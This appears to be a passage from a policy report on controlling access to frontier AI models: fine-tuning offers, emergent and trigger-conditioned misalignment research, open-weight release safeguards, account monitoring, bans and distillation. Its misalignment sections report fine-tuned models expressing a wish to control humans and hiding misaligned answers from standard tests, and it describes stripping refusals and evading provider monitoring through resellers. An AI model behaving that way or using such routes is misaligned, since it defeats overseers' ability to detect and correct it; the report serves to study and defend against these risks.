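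It is less clear which models Google lets customers fine-tune. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026) lists four groups of models. But in the same month, a customer who could see only the 2.5 models posted an *Allowlist request* for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on Google's developer forum.

Anthropic has offered fine-tuning for only one model, Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon's Bedrock service. Shankaran, the founder of the software company CallSphere, writes that customers cannot fine-tune any later Claude model. *Claude Haiku 3*, an entry in a third-party tracker, lists the model's retirement date as 20 April 2026. However, Tessl, another software company, describes Claude fine-tuning on Bedrock as still available.

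| Provider | Models | Who may fine-tune them | Checks the provider describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Existing active customers, until 6 January 2027 | Tests of the finished model in 13 categories |
| Microsoft | o4-mini, GPT-5, GPT-4o, some open-weight models | GPT-5 by invitation; GPT-4o for current customers | Screening of the data, then tests of the finished model |
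| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite, 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash | Google Cloud customers, possibly with approval for 3.1 | An optional evaluation after training |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, if Bedrock still accepts jobs | Amazon Bedrock customers | Not known |

None of these lists includes a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos. Whatever their reasons, the leading providers already don't offer fine-tuning for their strongest models.

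### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and expressed a wish to control humans. Fine-tuning on the same requests with secure answers did not have this effect.

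The share of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because they produced interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

OpenAI researchers found that training a model on bad advice misaligns it more than training it on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on any set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.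 The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder to detect when screening training data.

Later experiments found similar effects in open-weight models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), the share ranged from about 17% to 35% across models and fields, and training on good answers rarely caused problems. These studies used different questions and graders, so their rates are not directly comparable.

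Fine-tuning on insecure code causes misalignment less reliably than fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed that insecure code had this effect in GPT-4o, but when they trained 12 open-weight models on it twice each, only two became misaligned both times, each with more than 200 billion parameters. Bad medical advice affected all 12, although the researchers note that their test questions about harm and safety overlap with medical advice.

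Nearly all these experiments used data that researchers had deliberately made bad. An honest customer would include such data only by accident, for example by training a model on old code full of security flaws. Wang and colleagues tested mixtures of good and bad data and found misalignment once 25% of the health answers were wrong or 75% of the code was insecure. A hospital vendor is unlikely to have that many faulty letters. The risk from clean data seems much smaller. Wang and colleagues saw some misalignment after training on ordinary human-written text, but only when the model had also become slightly incoherent or had started out slightly misaligned.

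### Causes

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training and found patterns they call persona features. The most important one responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. When fine-tuning rewards bad advice, the easiest adjustment may be to act more like a character who would give it, and that character behaves badly on other subjects too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes several other studies that reached similar conclusions by different methods.

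Schreiber and Goldstein add that the damage often comes late in training. When models were trained on insecure code, stopping early avoided the damage in five of seven cases while keeping at least 90% of the skill being learned. With bad medical advice, stopping early never achieved both. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found none that gave better behaviour at the same or lower training error. The two results are compatible if a model can already do the task well while its training error is still falling.

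Customers of a hosted service may be unable to stop fine-tuning before the model becomes misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein trained for a single pass through the data, and in one case the last safe stopping point was step 8 of 40. OpenAI's service would have saved the model only at the end of that pass. For GPT-4o, the researchers instead cut the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

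### Repairs that hide the problem

Retraining a damaged model on good data appears to work well. Wang and colleagues repaired a GPT-4o model damaged by training on insecure code by retraining it on about 120 examples of secure code. Retraining on correct health advice worked almost as well.

A provider could also prevent the damage during training. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on small open-weight models. The best overall was to mix 5% safety examples into the training data, choosing examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probabilities than a normal model did. This reduced emergent misalignment by about 94% on average and barely affected how well a model learned to answer questions in Faroese. Another method, which penalised the model for moving away from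 its original behaviour, also reduced misalignment. But it stopped the model from learning arithmetic in which the usual symbols had new meanings, so applying it to every fine-tuning job could make some legitimate ones fail.

Kaczér and colleagues wanted a defence that would still let a model learn the customer's narrow task, and the added safety examples allowed this even when the task was harmful. A model trained on insecure code wrote insecure code about as often as it did without the safety examples. That suits a security school that needs insecure code for exercises, but a software company that trained on such code by mistake would still have a model that writes it.

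More seriously, a repair can hide the misalignment from the usual tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on ordinary helpful conversations mixed with 20% insecure code. It passed the standard test, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the instructions asked for answers in the format of a computer program.

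Retraining afterwards reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. After 10,000 good examples, 0.41% of GPT-4o's answers in the program format were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without that format. A tester who drew 100 independent answers in the format would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing a misaligned one, and would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance. A tester who did not know which format to use could easily miss the problem.

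### Rules for fine-tuning

The simplest rule is to forbid fine-tuning of the most capable models. The provider then has fewer versions to test, and nobody can weaken the refusals of a model like Astra through its service. This hurts people whose needs a general model does not meet. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who creates fictional characters with GPT-4.1 said that instructions and reference documents could not produce a consistent personality. In a reply to Austin's *Request* on Google's forum, someone who runs a Korean document-editing service feared a "painful" move to another platform. Some of these customers will turn to open-weight models, which they can fine-tune without any provider checking the result.

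A provider can instead restrict fine-tuning to vetted customers, as Microsoft does with GPT-5. This makes it harder to remove safeguards deliberately, and large companies with an account manager will probably find it tolerable. Small companies may wait months for an invitation or never get one. Vetting also does little to prevent accidental damage, because a reputable hospital can upload faulty data as easily as anyone else.

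Another option is to require a fresh impact review after a material change. The difficulty is to define "material". The number of examples is a poor guide, since about 120 were enough to reverse a model's behaviour in Wang's repair experiment. A threshold of computing power, which EU law uses for some modifiers, has the same weakness. It makes more sense to look at what changed in the model's behaviour and use. A sensible rule would require a review in any of these cases:

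- The altered model refuses noticeably less, or does noticeably better on dangerous tasks, than the model it came from.
- The training data concerns a field where bad advice can injure people, such as medicine.
- The customer gives the model new tools or a new group of users.
- The customer repeats the training on a different base model, as many OpenAI customers may have to do elsewhere after January.

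To apply the first test, the provider has to run a short automatic check after every job. The check should include questions that resemble the customer's own data, because Dubiński's models failed only on those. The provider can also look inside the model. In Wang's experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared. Nobody knows whether this would reveal other kinds of damage. For legitimate users, the main drawbacks are delay and false alarms. A vendor that retrains every week could tolerate an automatic check but not a full review each time, so the full review should be limited to material changes.

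Finally, the provider can write inherited limits into the contract. The hospital vendor would promise to keep the original model's restrictions, impose them on the hospital, and report any failure it finds. This rule costs users the least and lets them start at once. But it makes the vendor responsible for a change it may be unable to detect, and a small company may have to pay for insurance or outside testing before it can safely sign. The provider would also depend on the vendor to report problems that neither of them has tested for.

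An automatic check after every job, plus a full review of material changes, seems the best of these rules against accidental damage, because only testing can reveal a fault the customer doesn't know about. Vetting is still useful for models that could do serious harm without their refusals, and a contract can cover what happens after the provider hands over access. A complete ban is easiest to justify for a model like Astra, at least until providers can show that their tests catch hidden misalignment.

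## What can be controlled once weights are published

Customers who lose a hosted fine-tuning service can switch to an open-weight model and alter it as they like. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched one such model, Kimi K3, as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. At its launch, K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot could have closed accounts, added filters or withdrawn the model during the eleven days before it published the weights, but afterwards it could control only the copy on its own servers.

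### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes weights can't recall them or see what people do with the model. Misuse of open weights probably looks rarer than it is, because no provider has a record of the requests.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that a few hundred steps of further training can undo the usual safeguards inside a model. Attackers may not even need to retrain the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused a few cyber tasks, but testers easily got past the refusals.

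The developer has most of its control before it publishes the weights. Until then, it can decide what the model learns, test the model, delay the release and choose the licence.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible. A normal safety test measures how often the released model refuses harmful requests, which is of little use if anyone can train the refusals away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers instead took the role of an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

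The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, where it could use a web browser, and separately in hacking.

In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other tests. OpenAI had rated o3 below its High threshold. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the altered model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

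The hacking results were weaker. Training on 264 exercises produced a gain too small to distinguish from chance, and the model solved none of five simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, misusing its tools and giving up too early, which have little to do with security. Developers have since improved these general skills, so the result is weak evidence about newer open models.

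OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, before publishing the weights, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could alter the model to reach the High level and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach High. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

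The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated what gpt-oss added. But they used little training data and simple supporting software, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Attackers can also apply methods invented years later to the same weights, which is a reason to leave a wide margin below the threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of releases that each add little could together bring open models to the High level.

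OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards for any model rated High. The study therefore implies that the company can't publish the weights of a stronger model that reaches this rating unless it finds a protection that survives fine-tuning.

Other developers follow their own rules, or none. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes making the degree of openness depend on a risk assessment, because developers have no common standard for when to publish. Even government testers have been less thorough than OpenAI was with gpt-oss. In its July 2026 comparison, AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' best performance and said it had probably underestimated them slightly.

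### The eleven days before Kimi K3's weights

A developer can also offer a hosted version first and publish the weights after outsiders have tested it. Moonshot's schedule left time for this, whether or not Moonshot intended it. On 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a joint assessment of K3's cyber abilities.

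CAISI (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a weakly defended company. The best US models averaged 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity. But K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

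Moonshot published the weights on the date it had announced. The assessment gave defenders a few days' warning, but the testers apparently could not postpone the release. They also had time for only a small set of tests, partly because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. A staged release would do more if the developer committed in advance to stopping it at a specified test result.

### What licences forbid

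Developers usually publish weights with a licence, and some licences prohibit harmful uses. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, applies to anyone who uses or distributes the model. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out need separate permission from Meta. An attached policy bans uses such as weapons development, military work and malware. It also withholds the licence from companies based in the European Union, although people there may use products that contain the model. A private hospital in Lyon could therefore buy a chatbot built on Llama 4 by an American vendor, but would have no licence to download the model and run it itself.

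If a user breaks these terms, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. Meta has no technical way to check that the user has deleted it.

The BigScience research collaboration published BLOOM in 2022 under a Responsible AI License, or RAIL. Anyone who passes on BLOOM or an altered version must impose the same restrictions on the next user. Among other things, the licence prohibits using the model to give medical advice, interpret medical results or predict that a person will commit a crime. A hospital could use BLOOM to shorten a discharge letter but not to explain a blood test to a patient. This is a heavy restriction on a careful hospital, given that a criminal would ignore the clause. The licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but BigScience can't do this to a copy on someone else's computer.

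Moonshot's licences are mainly about money and attribution. Kimi K2, the model before K3, has a modified MIT licence. It doesn't restrict the purpose of use, but products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes a stricter clause from K3's licence. If a business sells access to hosted models and, together with its affiliates, has taken in more than $20 million over 12 months, it must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.

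A developer could sue someone who breaks a licence, but it would first have to identify the person, who may be in a country whose courts won't help. Whether copyright protects weights is also unsettled. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on a contract, and someone who got the file from a stranger may never have agreed to one. The victim of an attack that used the model is not a party to the licence and usually can't enforce it.

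Meta has enforced its terms against unauthorised sharing. In March 2023, after the weights of the first Llama model leaked from a release restricted to approved researchers, it sent takedown notices to sites that helped people get them. Terms against misuse are harder to enforce. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model. Meta said that this was unauthorised and broke its policy, but the weights were already in China. No developer appears to have won a court judgment over the harmful use of downloaded weights, and licences mostly influence companies that have lawyers and something to lose.

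### Download sites and cloud hosts

A download site can remove a model more quickly than a court can. Hugging Face removed GPT-4chan, a model its creator had trained on posts from an abusive internet forum, in 2022, but other people already had copies. As with the leaked Llama weights, removal made the model harder to find but not unavailable.

Pressure on cloud hosts works better when the model is very large. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and its files take up 1.56 terabytes. Holding them in fast memory alone would take 20 specialised processors with 80 gigabytes each, so most users will rent access from a company that runs the model. That company can see their requests, filter them and close accounts, much as the original developer could. On the day of publication, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, most of them at Moonshot's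 own price. Unless the hosts adopt similar rules, an attacker can choose the most lenient one, or rent processors and run K3 without any host's filters.

Moonshot could use the separate agreements under its revenue clause to require large hosts to monitor for misuse. There is no sign that it wrote the clause for this purpose, but enforcing such a rule against a few dozen hosts would be much easier than enforcing it against everyone who downloads the model.

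Hosts lose their influence as smaller models improve, because an attacker may be able to do at home what once needed a data centre. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the leading models within a year or less.

Governments can also pressure hosts and download sites. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. It is unclear whether weights count as speech under US law. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case they do.

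China could also restrict its developers. In July 2026 it was reportedly considering export limits on open weights (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). President Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a speech that month. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government has not decided how to balance the two. A Chinese ban would affect K3's successors but not the copies of K3 already abroad.

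### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

All these measures leave the model's abilities intact. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether a developer could publish a model that had never learned dangerous material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and for some of them filtered this material out of the training text.

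The filter first looked for terms taken from papers on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The strict version removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. A looser version, used in the last phase of training, passed the suspicious documents to a small classifier and kept those it rated harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

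The researchers tested the models with harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and bioterrorism, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions whose answers models could guess without the question text. They also used a version that did not present the answers side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and reasoning.

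The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier protections had withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly disabled an alternative protection added after training.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks used little training in absolute terms. Each took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. They expect good training text to be the greater obstacle, since the stand-in dataset and its test cost more than $200,000 to make. They don't know how much harder it would be to assemble truly dangerous material, or how well a model would learn from it.

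A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. The researchers found that it helped to combine filtering with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of selected topics. But none of their defences held when the model was both trained further and given relevant documents. The experiment used small models that were weak for their size, had not been trained as chatbots and only answered multiple-choice questions. A large model that can reason about biology might work out some of what the filter removed.

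OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that a milder filter does little. The company removed some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without that reduction. Filtering also seems poorly suited to cybersecurity. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but that models learn hacking skills as they learn to program. A developer could hardly remove programming from the training data of a model meant for programming.

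### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, US officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, and the technology industry campaigned against the idea. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open weights to the open-source software that most of the internet runs on. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories in early August, including NVIDIA, Amazon and OpenAI, which signed later than most. The final count was more than 270.

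Both sides have commercial interests. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models would benefit from tighter scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has said this could amount to regulatory capture.

Research is one of the best arguments for open weights. Schreiber and Goldstein could test emergent misalignment in 12 models because the weights were available, and some of AISI's safety work also requires them. Open weights also increase competition, because any company can adapt a model and sell the result without asking its developer. They reduce prices too, for attackers as well as legitimate users. AISI put the cost of a long simulated attack at about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $85 with Anthropic's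 Opus 4.6.

Someone who holds the weights also doesn't depend on a single supplier. OpenAI will shut down its customers' fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models in January 2027, but nobody can do that to a hospital that runs its own copy of an open model. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* makes a similar case for activists under authoritarian governments, who need tools that no company or official can switch off. This independence is incomplete. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China gives models away to make other countries dependent on the services around them. Users can keep Moonshot's K3 indefinitely, but they still need Moonshot or a competitor to produce a better model.

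The argument over whether published weights help defenders is more evenly balanced. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that has stopped one attack can protect against vast numbers of others. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

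Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a ban but rejects the letter's claim that open weights favour defenders. In a statement published by Anthropic, he argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while protecting the population would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Tech Policy Press similarly argues that a ban would be a terrible idea, but that this doesn't justify exempting open models from the duty to reduce risks.

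A limit on publishing the most dangerous models seems right, because most of the benefits of open weights don't depend on them. A researcher who studies misalignment or a hospital that summarises letters can manage with a model well below the frontier. The limit should also be stricter for biology than for cybersecurity. A defender can use the same model as the attacker to find and repair a software flaw, but even with a model's help, a country can't vaccinate its population in a week.

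### How long a closed model stays ahead

A company that restricts a closed model delays access to its capabilities only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Estimates of that delay differ by more than a factor of two. Some come from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, and others from government testers such as CAISI. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

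| Date | Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, average | 3 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

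How long restrictions delay public access to an equal model also depends on what counts as equal. Anthropic gave its partners Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish The Last Ones, on 7 April 2026. Less than four months later, K3, which can also finish it, was free to download. By that measure, Anthropic's restrictions delayed public access very little. But K3 finished once in ten attempts and Mythos Preview three times. K3 also failed to take over any target in ExploitBench, which suggests that it was still well behind.

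As of early December 2026, a reasonable estimate is that restricting a leading closed model delays unrestricted access to similar cyber abilities by about six months (probably four to eight). GPT-6 Astra was released on 3 September, so an open equivalent would arrive around March 2027, probably between January and May. It could well take longer, because AISI's figures don't show how soon open models can match a jump as large as Astra's. Tight restrictions may also lengthen the delay by preventing rivals from training on the model's answers. The estimate assumes that Chinese companies keep publishing their best models.

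Six months is enough time for Microsoft or Google to fix many flaws, but publishing the fixes also helps attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned the published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 per release. Defenders therefore benefit from the delay only if fixes reach people's machines quickly, which is hardest for organisations like the hospital, with old equipment and few technical staff.

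## How providers monitor use, withdraw access and protect weights

A provider that keeps a model on its own servers can continue to monitor customers after approving them. It needs to, because some attackers pass vetting and thieves take over honest customers' accounts. Monitoring works only as long as nobody steals the weights.

### From login to appeal

Suppose the nurse logs in to the hospital's system and asks its chatbot to shorten a patient's record. The vendor's software sends the request to the provider with an API key, a secret code that identifies the vendor's account. Before any person or software reads the text of the request, the provider checks that the key is valid and that the account's tier includes the requested model.

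A classifier then checks the request and often the answer. The provider can let the answer through, block it or, as Anthropic does with Fable, pass the request to a weaker model. Because the classifier runs on every request, it has to be fast and cheap to run, so it will miss some attacks and block some legitimate requests.

The provider also keeps a record of the exchange, usually for a limited time. In 2025, OpenAI normally kept the logs it used to monitor its API for up to 30 days. Slower programs search such records for patterns that no single request reveals, such as hundreds of accounts that share payment details and send nearly identical questions. Users also report abuse, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats these reports as the second half of its system. Human investigators handle the serious cases and try to find out who is behind an account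 and what other accounts that person has.

Anthropic can then warn the user, suspend the account or close it. If it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it may demand proof of identity first. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that a banned user can still log in to fill out an appeal form, and that people with consumer accounts can download their data. The company promises to reply as soon as it can. Someone who uses Claude to plan holidays can wait for a reply, but a hospital whose vendor was banned by mistake may not be able to.

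### Bans and appeals in numbers

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is about eight times the 1.45 million given in the January edition for the previous six months. The table also includes figures that Anthropic (2025) published in February and August of that year. The appeals figures for late 2025 come from No AI Lockout, a campaign for banned users that reproduces Anthropic's data.

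| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

These totals count accounts rather than people, and a single reseller can run more than 20,000 accounts at once, so much of the increase could come from relatively few organisations. The totals also combine every reason for a ban, from signing up in the wrong country to writing malware.

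The success rate of appeals tripled in 2026, perhaps because Anthropic made more mistakes or because it became more willing to correct them. The 42,000 overturned bans are about 0.4% of all bans in the period, roughly the lowest plausible error rate. If users who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. The true number is probably much closer to 42,000, because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. But some honest users will also have given up, and No AI Lockout complains that most people can only submit a form and then hear nothing.

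Investigators study a tiny fraction of these accounts in detail. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to build attack tools such as malware. OpenAI counts networks instead of accounts, and said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 since February 2024. Neither figure measures what share of the abuse the company caught.

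The companies do not report how long an abuser usually goes unnoticed, and give durations only for some individual cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API keys and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Vetting could not have prevented this, because the key belonged to a legitimate customer. In another case, Anthropic detected copying by the Chinese company MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

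### When other companies stand in between

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models through their clouds. The cloud company has the customer's account, payment details and logs. Amazon has told customers of its Bedrock service that the developers of the models can't see their requests. A hospital may find this reassuring, but it prevents Anthropic from comparing suspicious traffic on Bedrock with traffic on its own API. Unauthorized resellers take advantage of this. Anthropic found networks of fraudulent accounts spread across its API and several clouds, so no single ban could shut them down. It now shares technical signs of abuse with cloud companies and other AI labs.

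Deploying through a vendor creates a similar problem, because banning the vendor for one customer's abuse also cuts off its other customers, such as a hospital. Since 2025, OpenAI has let developers attach a scrambled identifier for each of their users, so that it can block one person without blocking the rest. This works only if the vendor is honest, because a vendor could hide a customer by giving them a new identifier every day. The vendor can also investigate better than the provider, because it knows which hospital a request came from and can ask what the nurse who sent it was doing.

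Some customers want the provider to keep no records. A hospital has good reason to ask for this, because its requests contain patients' histories. The provider can still use a classifier to stop an openly dangerous question as the request passes through. But it has no records to search for patterns afterwards, and if the police report an attack a month later, its investigators can't reconstruct what happened. Anthropic lists the abuse of zero-retention arrangements among the ways researchers at state institutions in hostile countries get around its controls.

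A provider could compromise by keeping the classifier's scores and deleting the text. Investigators could then see that an account's scores had come close to the limit 500 times in a week, but not what the user had asked. That seems enough for a chatbot that summarises letters. For a model that writes exploits, investigators need to be able to read the text, wherever it is stored.

### Resold and stolen access

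Resellers sell access to people whom the provider would turn away. They get this access by opening accounts under false names, paying with stolen cards or using keys stolen from real customers, who may end up paying the bill. A reseller's customers can include developers in China who just want help with their code and criminals who want to stay anonymous, but to the provider they all look like the reseller's fake accounts.

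On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) linked this trade to actual attacks. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described a rise since September in attacks by AI agents. The agency explained that attackers combine ready-made hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC thought that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of what it had seen.

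The agency did not estimate how many attackers used resold accounts and how many used open models. The proportions matter for deciding how much effort to put into enforcement. If most attackers rely on resellers, providers could stop many attacks by closing accounts faster. If most could easily switch to an open model, better enforcement would mainly make attacks somewhat less capable or more expensive. Providers should still act against resellers, if only because the victims of stolen keys are their own customers, but expecting a large fall in attacks would be optimistic.

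### Distillation by other laboratories

Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic complains that competitors covertly distil Claude through fake accounts. In February 2026, it attributed 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September, it reported further campaigns by seven laboratories, all based in China, and the totals it gave for five of them make the earlier figure look small.

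| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two groups |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

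The five totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February figure. The other two laboratories are harder to measure. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up its own resale service through a shell company, probably to collect its users' conversations. A laboratory that buys records doesn't need an account that Anthropic could ban.

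Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter to US lawmakers. The letter described what Anthropic called the largest known attack of its kind on Anthropic, as AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reported. According to Lawfare, the letter cited more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts and 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. If Anthropic counted exchanges the same way both times, at least 122 million of the 151 million in the September total were not in the letter. Either Alibaba did most of its copying after 5 June, or Anthropic's first count missed most of it. Bans did not stop the campaign, because Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group of accounts when Anthropic closed the first.

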